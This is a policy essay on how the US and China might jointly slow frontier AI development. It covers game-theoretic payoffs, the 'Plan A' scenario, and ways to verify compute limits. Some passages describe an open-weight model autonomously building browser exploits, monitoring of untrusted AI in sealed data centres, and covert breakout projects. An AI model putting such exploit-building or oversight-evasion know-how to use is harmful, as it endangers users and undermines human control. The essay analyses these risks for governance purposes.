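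Revenue from deployment also pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI expects this kind of growth to give Anthropic and OpenAI a larger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Two more years at that rate would multiply it almost sevenfold. Investors might not pay for such growth if new models stopped improving, but an agreement that capped only model capabilities would not limit it. T could then rise every year, and the threshold would rise with it unless R rose at least as fast. A ten-year agreement would probably also have to limit the number of chips or make them hard to use for training.

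### Where use ends and research begins

A rule that banned only large training runs would miss most of the research. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small share of what three AI companies spent on computing power for research and development. Most of the rest goes on experiments and other preparatory work. A country could obey the ban for years while collecting better methods, then use them all in a single run.

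A stricter rule would have to sort activities by what they do for the next generation of models. One possible division is this:

| Activity | Effect on the frontier | Treatment in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving existing models to the public | Little, apart from revenue | Allow |
| Adapting a model to a task such as reading X-rays | Little, if general ability stays the same | Allow below the ceiling |
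| Making models cheaper to run | Often makes the next model cheaper too | Limit or share |
| Using AI agents to do AI research | Speeds up progress directly | Restrict closely |
| Training a model above the ceiling | Moves the frontier | Ban |

The use in the fourth row is the hardest to police, because the same model can write software for a bank and for an AI laboratory. This use is also growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

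Even a small leak of computing power into AI research could support many agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If 1 per cent of them worked on AI research, there would be between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents doing so. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. A slowdown would rule out systems that capable, and each of today's agents is much less useful for research. But the forecast shows why limiting the share of chips used for research, even to 20 per cent, gives less protection as the permitted systems get better at research.

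The limit would therefore have to apply to the user and the purpose as well as to the model. AI developers might have to accept restrictions on their own agents that hospitals and banks would not face. Scientists in other fields would need an exemption, because banning AI from all research would lose much of the benefit of deployment. According to Epoch AI, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledge using language models. Some of that mathematics will be useful to AI developers, so no rule will perfectly separate AI development from other research. Verification is a separate problem, because inspectors might not be able to tell civilian work from prohibited work.

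### Help with monitoring, and harm from systems already in use

Existing AI could make a slowdown easier to maintain. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon points out that satellites now photograph the whole surface of the Earth several times a day, producing far more images than people can examine, and that machine learning is well suited to examining them. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre, and AI could extend this work to thousands of sites. Detecting violations earlier would reduce how much each country needs to trust the other, as it did in the illustration based on Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

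Negotiators could also use language models to compare English and Chinese drafts, or to look for clauses the other side might read differently. A model's prediction of Beijing's reaction would still be a guess, and each government would have reason to distrust a tool the other had built.

Systems already in use also pose dangers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Without human help, it studied published security fixes for the Firefox browser and built attacks that worked on versions without those fixes. It broke into six versions for about $1,000 each, and the web pages it made could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. So far, the share of American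 adults reporting cyber incidents has not detectably risen in polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September.

A slowdown would give defenders time to deliver fixes faster while attackers waited for better models, but perhaps not much time. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If open-weight models kept catching up at that pace while closed models stopped improving, then within about half a year anyone could download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. The two governments could not recall a model once people had downloaded it, so to prevent this they would have to agree on which models developers may release as well as which they may train.

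Patricia Kim, another contributor to the Brookings collection, sees misuse by terrorists and rogue states as a threat to both countries, and her colleague Ryan Hass thinks that reciprocal limits on harmful uses could make US-China relations more stable. Joint work against misuse would raise R if racing countries would be unlikely to do it. Misuse could also damage the agreement. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, many in Washington would blame Beijing and call for an end to the slowdown, even if China had kept to every limit.

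## Cooperating on advanced AI after the slowdown

A government deciding whether to enter a slowdown will also consider what comes after it. Holding back now is worth more to a government that expects to share in more advanced AI later than to one that expects the slowdown to end in another race, or in a settlement that gives nearly everything to its rival.

### How the last step changes the first

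The following example is an illustration and comes from no published proposal. Suppose that R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, counting everything up to the end of the slowdown. A country then gains by racing whatever its rival does, so the first step is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that if both countries hold back, there is a probability c that they go on to develop advanced AI together, which would be worth 4 more to each. If either has raced, that opportunity is gone. R rises to 3 + 4c and the other payoffs stay the same, so restraint is the better reply to restraint when

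3 + 4c > 5

c > 1/2.

| Chance of later cooperation (c) | R, including the later gain | Game at the first step | Confidence needed in the rival now (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 5 | Crossover | 100% |
| 60% | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 71% |
| 75% | 6 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 100% | 7 | Stag hunt | 33% |

Game theorists solve linked games like this by starting with the last step. If each country will do better by racing for superintelligence at that step, whatever the other does, both will race. Then c is zero and the first step is a prisoner's dilemma again. The last step can reward earlier restraint only if it is a stag hunt or if something enforces cooperation. Even in a stag hunt, c may be low, because the two countries could still end up in the equilibrium where both race.

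The later gain also has to depend on restraint now. If a country that had raced could still take part in the joint effort, T would rise as much as R and the temptation to race would remain. The middle step, using existing AI, can help. If it adds one point to R that a country would forgo by racing, c needs to exceed only 1/4.

### Dividing the gains

Cooperation after the slowdown can take many forms, and the two countries will rank them differently. They would have to agree on who controls the computers, whose values the AI systems follow, who can order the systems to stop, and who gets the wealth they create.

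In the example, the joint gain is 8 and each country gets half. If the split is unequal, a country will hold back only if c times its share is more than 2. When later cooperation is certain, each country needs a share of more than 2, and a country offered less will race. Doubt about later cooperation narrows the range of divisions that both would accept. Each needs more than 2.67 when c is 75 per cent, and no division satisfies both when c is 50 per cent. A country that is ahead may have a larger T and need a larger share. If its T is 6 and the other country's is still 5, no division works unless c is above 62.5 per cent.

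In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon models states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more readily when they expect a long future together, because a state that cheats today would lose years of cooperation. Fearon agrees that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, since it must live with them for longer. He thinks this may help explain the damaging standoffs in trade and arms control talks.

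An example shows both effects. Suppose a deal gives one country a yearly payoff of 4 and the other 2, while racing gives each 1. A country that cheats on the deal gets 5 for one year, after which both race permanently. The country with the smaller share will cheat if it values next year's payoff at less than 75 per cent of this year's. If it values next year's payoff at 80 per cent, it will keep a deal it has signed. But before signing, it will hold out for the larger share by racing for another year if it sees at least a 12.5 per cent chance that its rival will then accept the smaller one. If it values next year's payoff at 95 per cent, it will hold out for a chance of only about 3 per cent.

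An agreement on superintelligence might fix the balance of power permanently, so both sides would have strong reasons to hold out for better terms. During a race, they would also have a reason to settle quickly, because each month of delay is risky. A successful slowdown would remove that pressure, so the better it works, the longer the countries may negotiate over superintelligence. If they earned 1.8 a year from existing AI while they negotiated, instead of 1 from racing, the minimum chance needed to justify holding out at 80 per cent would fall from 12.5 to 2.5 per cent.

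Changes in relative strength make bargaining harder still. A country that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength later. Tingley finds that a longer time horizon then makes war more likely, because the country that expects to lose ground has more to fear from waiting. If a slowdown helps China catch up, the United States may want to settle the final terms at the start, or may leave the slowdown while it is still ahead.

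### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A*, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", covers all three steps in more detail than any other proposal. In its scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election, and the next president makes a deal with China. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo summarized the deal in four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible in case the agreement breaks down.

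| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| About 2029 | The two governments declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a common, rising ceiling on capability |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of the best human experts |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Those systems do most of the economy's work and research how to make stronger AI safe |
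| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AI systems they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows |

The limits apply mainly to training methods, while computing power keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites figures from a supplement to the scenario, in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. The AI Futures Project prefers this to a freeze on chips because new methods can leak to secret projects, whereas large numbers of chips are hard to hide.

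Under "total research transparency", AI companies publish how they train their models and open their research to outsiders, while customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives the main benefit, which is that people could find out what is scary and stop doing it. But companies do not make their frontier models open-weight, and *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1's unofficial guide to the scenario, quotes two reasons. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and a secret project could use one to start an intelligence explosion. In the scenario's default path, AI goes from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months.

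Open research lets other companies and countries catch up. The AI Futures Project intends this because it does not want one company or government to control the most capable systems. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 8 per cent. By 2040 the United States has 35 per cent, China has 20 per cent, and the rest is elsewhere. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and part of the wealth.

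AI is deployed so widely in the scenario that by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Astral Codex Ten describes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Growth this fast could start another race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore cap growth at one doubling a year and confine the fastest-growing industry to special zones that all parties monitor.

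During the pause, developers keep their expert-level systems in sealed data centres, monitored by AI systems from other companies and countries, in case they are untrustworthy. Developers first use the systems to find ways of checking whether AI research can be trusted. If that succeeds, the systems do the equivalent of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. In 2040 governments give aligned AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders keep control of everyday policy. Any human leader would then find it much harder to break the agreement, but whose values should prevail would still be unsettled. In the account by Astral Codex Ten, each country either builds in its own values or leaves the choice to companies and individuals, and the AI systems bargain over the conflicts.

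### How long to wait

The AI Futures Project does not recommend the longest possible pause. Astral Codex Ten explains that arms control treaties tend to expire or collapse. The START treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms will also make secret projects easier. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country could hide about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, and would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

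Friedman reports that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent annually, and the agreement would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting five years intact and a 52 per cent chance of lasting ten. With these figures as values of c in the linked example, each country must be 53 per cent sure at the start that its rival will cooperate if the last step comes after five years, and 93 per cent sure if it comes after ten. An impaired agreement might still lead to cooperation, and an intact one might fail at the final negotiation, so the calculation shows only how much the confidence needed for the first step depends on the length of the second.

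Waiting also makes the final step safer if researchers use the time well. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in ten years, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. Even with Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

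Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes him as hoping the attempt would at least persuade leaders to move to "Plan S", a full shutdown. The AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious option and says the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AI would help safety research more than it endangered people. Someone who expects the two governments to keep an agreement for decades has less reason to hurry towards the last step.

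### What deters a breakout

Computing power built for the slowdown would make a later race faster. In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson compares this buildup to building with dry tinder while a fire burns outside the city. Computing power in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the agreement could also use every banned method, since researchers would have published them all.

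A LessWrong reader objected to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the grounds that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a laboratory has. This makes a one-day intelligence explosion less plausible, but even if such experiments delayed it by several weeks, the other country would have little time to respond.

A failed slowdown could thus leave both countries worse off than an immediate race. Suppose that in the linked example a collapse lowers each country's payoff by 2. The payoff for restraint becomes 3 + 4c − 2(1 − c), and c has to exceed 2/3 instead of 1/2.

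Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize or destroy them, so America's go in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The chips in them also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running. If the deal ends, both sides lose the computing power they have added and return roughly to where they began, with some older chips kept in storage in about the same proportions as before the deal. This goes further than threatening to sabotage a country racing alone, because both countries accept the vulnerability in advance.

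Davidson doubts that a country would carry out the threat. If the United States broke out of the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but would then lose its own. Its disadvantage in computing power would also grow, from about 1 to 2 under the deal to 1 to 10 in stored chips. The American project might already have copied its models elsewhere. To prevent a quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies.

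Solving the game backwards shows that a threat nobody would carry out cannot deter anyone. In the catastrophe model with W = 10, D = 90 and q = 20 per cent, an even race is worth −18 to each country. China would prefer mutual destruction to an even race if destruction reliably ended the race and China's loss from it was less than 18. It might accept a somewhat larger loss if the American breakout had already gained a head start. Destruction would do more damage every year as the economy comes to depend on AI, so the threat becomes less believable while a breakout becomes faster.

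Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. He prefers to begin instead by limiting chips and letting methods advance slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if destruction proved reliable, but they would find it very hard to give up chips that were already earning money.

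Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, partly agrees. According to hardlyworking1, he thinks building so many data centres is wise only if rapid growth brings large safety benefits, inspections are reliable and the threat of destruction works. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that a version that limits computing power might be easier to enforce and asks for someone to work it out in detail. Plan A's design guards better against secret projects and Davidson's against sudden breakouts, so the choice depends largely on which danger is greater.

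### Who decides what is too dangerous

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, says the plan is only half an agreement because it specifies how governments can monitor and destroy each other's chips but gives no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

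Every new method could restart the bargaining Fearon describes, with each government free to delay or threaten. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are meant to produce different outcomes from those that power alone would dictate. Either country might also use the destruction system for reasons unrelated to AI safety, as China might if it depended less on AI than the United States did. A missile launch shows clearly on radar, but the only sign of an AI breakout might be that experts who usually disagree had agreed that one had begun or might have begun.

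The AI Futures Project replied that its writers had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better one. They argue that open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present race. That may be true once the system exists, but the critic mainly argues that governments might refuse to sign. In the linked example, a country cannot tell whether its share will be worth more than 2 if it cannot predict how disputes will end.

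Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan would give states dangerous control over research, computing and industry. AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that private companies would still develop AI, that regulators would ban only the most dangerous methods, and that the public could inspect the evidence. It adds that the American government can already see into data centres if it chooses. Publishing the research would spread knowledge more widely, but would not by itself stop a government from misusing the monitoring equipment. The LessWrong critique also points out that most AI use under the plan would have no guarantee against companies recording it. The AI Futures Project says the plan could work with much more private use.

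Krier also notes that the scenario does not settle what happens to Taiwan. Other critics share Friedman's doubt that any terms would suit both governments. Mowshowitz thinks such terms would be hard to find, but adds that peace treaties often look impossible until both sides want one badly enough. Kokotajlo concedes that if China catches up on its own, it will have less reason to sign, although the US will then have more reason to.

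### One laboratory or many

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build advanced AI together. They reject disarmament as a template because AI, unlike a warhead, can also cure diseases and create wealth. They add that the country that is ahead can share a model at almost no cost. But a simple promise to share would not be credible, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

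The proposed solution is to merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged lab enough money, chips and talent to stay ahead of every competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a country running one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model would still be far behind.

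The proposal settles the division of gains more clearly than Plan A does, but it could require a large concession from Washington. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so if an equal division covered all of it in both countries, Washington would have to give up about 43 per cent of its total. The joint laboratory would solve the problem of hidden models only while it was the best in the world. Either government could send its researchers home with everything they had learned and start a better laboratory in secret, so both would still need a way to detect such a project.

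Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider a stronger version, in which an international body has a monopoly on the technology. They find no clear case of major powers holding back from developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly would let development continue and would need less intrusive monitoring than restrictions on many national projects. But the countries would have to agree on who controlled the monopoly.

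Plan A uses parallel projects instead. Each country regulates its own companies, and all can check what the others are doing. Kokotajlo compares this to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which staff from both sides coordinated constantly even as Soviet spies tried to steal atomic bomb secrets. Parallel projects let each country keep its own institutions and values, and a mistake in one company's methods would not necessarily affect every system. But they also create more parties capable of a breakout. Davidson gives the example of Europe catching up and placing some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could not then stop a European breakout by itself, and China and Europe might attempt one together.

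### Sharing research without sharing the prize

In a 2022 draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager model a narrower bargain. Two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries until one of them reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. Research is costly and can cause accidents that harm both states.

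Under the pact, the laggard stops research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the pact ends and each does what is best for itself without it, which usually means a race. The leader gains because it no longer risks losing, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

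In one example, the pact works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather race. If it is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries. A larger penalty for losing can help the pact work. When the penalty falls from 4 to 1 per period, the pact fails at every gap because the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share.

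Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing research with it succeeds. While the laggard stands still, the leader pulls further ahead, until it no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and resumes the race while it still can. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared research keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. In some cases, the pact can survive even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, especially when transformative AI is far off or accidents would be damaging.

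Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without these weapons objected, and the final 1968 text also promised access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have. The treaty may not be the only reason, since American security guarantees also mattered. Some studies even find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue a bomb.

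A pact like this would require a lot from Beijing, which would receive a stream of older American research and accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first. In the linked example, China's share of the last step might well be worth less than 2. Plan A offers China much more, but publishing all research also closes the gap that makes Stafford and Trager's pact work. When the gap is near zero, the laggard in their model prefers to race, so Plan A has to rely on inspections and the threat of destruction.

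Each proposal and model covers different parts of the three-step plan:

| Source | Form | Slowing the frontier | Using existing systems | Cooperating on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Scenario | A common ceiling, then a pause | Very wide use, with a dividend for citizens | Parallel projects with open research, then a handover to AI in 2040 |
| Goldstein and Salib | Policy proposal | None | Both countries run the joint laboratory's models | One base model and an equal division of computing power |
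| Stafford and Trager | Formal model | The laggard stops and the leader continues | The laggard receives older discoveries | The leader makes the final breakthrough alone |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Formal model | Both advance at the speed of safety research | Firms profit from the capabilities they have | None |
| Fearon | Formal model | Enforcement of an agreement on any subject | None | Bargaining over the terms of an agreement |

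## Verifying a slowdown without exposing secrets

A slowdown can last only if each government can find out whether the other is secretly racing. A country that expects to be caught also has less to gain by cheating. But inspectors may learn more than they need to verify the slowdown, and a government that fears for its other secrets may prefer no agreement.

### How inspection changes the payoffs

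Suppose one country races in secret while the other holds back. Let d be the chance that the second country finds out in time to race too, in which case both get P. The payoffs for racing alone and for holding back alone become:

T: (1 − d)T + dP

S: (1 − d)S + dP

If d is 50 per cent in the 4-3-2-0 example, T falls from 3 to 2.5 and S rises from 0 to 1. The belief threshold then falls from 2/3 to 1 / (1.5 + 1), or 0.4.

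Inspection can also turn one game into another. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection reduces T to 5 − 4d, which is below R once d exceeds 1/2, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The figures for both examples are illustrations, since nobody has measured d:

| Chance of catching a cheat in time (d) | Confidence needed, 4-3-2-0 example | Confidence needed when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 |
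|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% | 55% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 60% | 33% | 50% |
| 75% | 22% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Inspection can give even a government that doubts the danger a reason to cooperate. In the catastrophe model with W = 10 and D = 90, a government that puts the chance of losing control at only 5 per cent races whatever its rival does if there is no inspection. If its rival would catch it cheating more than 53 per cent of the time, it prefers mutual restraint to cheating.

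Both countries must face a high enough chance of detection, d. Suppose, in the second example, that Beijing would catch an American breakout 75 per cent of the time, but Washington would catch a Chinese one only 40 per cent of the time. The expected payoff from breaking out, T, is then 2 for Washington and 3.4 for Beijing. Beijing still does better by racing, so the slowdown fails even though Washington is closely watched.

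False alarms have the opposite effect because they lower R. If there is a chance f that a false alarm ends a mutual slowdown and starts a race, R falls to (1 − f)R + fP. In the second example R becomes 3 − 2f, and the game is a stag hunt only if d exceeds (1 + f)/2. A risk of 5 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over ten years, and d would then have to exceed 70 per cent. Governments could lower f by rechecking any ambiguous signal before they respond, but that would give a real cheat more time.

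### Why states seldom let inspectors in

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race costs both sides money. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its good faith by opening its territory to the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is inspection itself, because the information that reassures a rival can also expose the state that provides it.

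In their model, one state may arm, and the other may respond by arming too or by attacking. Monitoring must reveal enough that a state would not gain by arming secretly (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the deal and exploiting what it has learned (the security requirement). A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

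The same conflict appears in the stag hunt. Suppose inspections in the 4-3-2-0 example catch half of all cheats but also leak secrets, which adds x to the payoff of a country that breaks out and subtracts x from the payoff of the one that held back. T becomes 2.5 + x and S becomes 1 − x, so the belief threshold is (1 + x)/2.5. Once x is above 2/3, each country needs more confidence that its rival will hold back than it would with no inspections. If x is above 1.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

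Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to confirm that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which spies could monitor without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

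Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, or on the American wish to stay ahead. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to differ widely, not at random, so we cannot infer from the 40 per cent figure how often the trade-off decided the outcome.

### Two tests of a technology

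The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two criteria to assess 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The first is whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If it has many uses, inspectors will also see much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

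| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits that states check through spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: close inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: hardly any agreements |

Inspections expose fewer secrets when a technology has few uses, as with nuclear technology. A government can often locate a rival's reactor from outside, but it needs inspectors to learn what is happening inside. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets. They mentioned no wider danger to security, since inspecting a civilian reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

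Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone". Only a system's inner workings would show whether it was meant for war, and the same algorithms might run a weapon and a company's products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest limiting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. But they acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the harm is done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for a superintelligence.

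Verifying a slowdown also differs from the problem Vaynman and Volpe had in mind, which was distinguishing military uses from civilian ones. A slowdown limits how capable a system may be, whatever its purpose, so inspectors only need to distinguish forbidden models from permitted ones.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but think a superintelligence project is an exception. With present methods, such a project would need the largest data centres, full of specialised chips, and satellites could see them being built. Inspecting it would also reveal little about the rest of the economy, because no economy yet depends on a superintelligence. They recommend keeping the chips that might train a superintelligence away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors can check the training chips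 without seeing the military ones.

They add that the checks can be far from perfect, because inspection might mainly serve to create some initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the treaty. The principle is sound, and Coe and Vaynman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. But how imperfect the checks can be depends on the payoffs. The 4-3-2-0 game is a stag hunt even without inspection, whereas in the other example the two sides must catch more than half of all cheating to make it one.

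Evidence from 2025 and 2026 weakens the claim that a secret project would stand out. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power it needs. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for both. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think rivals can probably see each other's projects well while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

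Better algorithms would make verification harder by reducing the number of chips a training run needs. If methods improved threefold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 400 in five. Progress could be even faster if AI research were automated, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating it.

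Faster methods would also leave less time to find a secret project. Plan A relies on an estimate that a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. Suppose the other side has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each year. Its chance of discovering the project within ten years is 65 per cent. If better methods shortened the project to two years, the chance would fall to 19 per cent, which is too low to prevent cheating in the second example.

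Companies also keep some capable models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that outsiders who test a company's public products learn nothing about systems it uses privately, perhaps for cyberattacks or unsafe research. So the US could not check China's compliance by testing Chinese chatbots.

The claim about the economy also has a weakness, because the chips that could build a superintelligence are already part of the economy, even if a superintelligence may not be yet. The more widely AI is used during a slowdown, the more civilian data centres inspectors will have to cover.

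Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strongest for a ban on superintelligence, as long as building one would still take a huge, dedicated project. It is weaker for a shared ceiling like Plan A's, because both countries would still have good reasons to run enormous data centres, and a forbidden model might be only somewhat better than the permitted ones.

### What each method can detect

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even then. The main methods differ greatly in what they detect and how soon they could be ready:

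| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy monitoring | Large data centres and their power supplies | Little that a rival cannot already see | In use |
| Chip records | Missing or undeclared chips | The size and location of a country's computing power | Possible now, with large gaps |
| Inspectors in data centres | The number of chips and how they are connected | Nearby secrets, and whatever staff let slip | Quick to arrange |
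| Confidential computing | Which code and model ran on a chip | Only the results of agreed tests, if the security holds | On some leading chips, but unproven against great powers |
| Devices on network cables | Whether a data centre's traffic fits its declared work | Little, if the records stay sealed | Small pilots |
| New controls built into chips | Forbidden work, which they could also block | Possibly a great deal, if the chip has hidden functions | Several years away |
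| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Anything the person knows | Possible now, but unreliable |

Satellites and spies give a government a broad picture of its rival's investment in chips and electricity. They also make it harder for the rival to leave a large site out of its declarations. But they can't reliably show what the chips are computing. Power use might offer some clues, and Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has a research project on power analysis.

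Chip records work because few factories make advanced chips, but they would start with some chips missing. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is so uncertain that an honest Chinese declaration and a badly incomplete one might both look plausible. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would require advanced American chips to include a way to verify their location. Governments would also have to decide whether to count older chips and the graphics cards in gaming computers, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Leaving them out would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but some AI work would go unmonitored.

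### Inspecting computations that leave no trace

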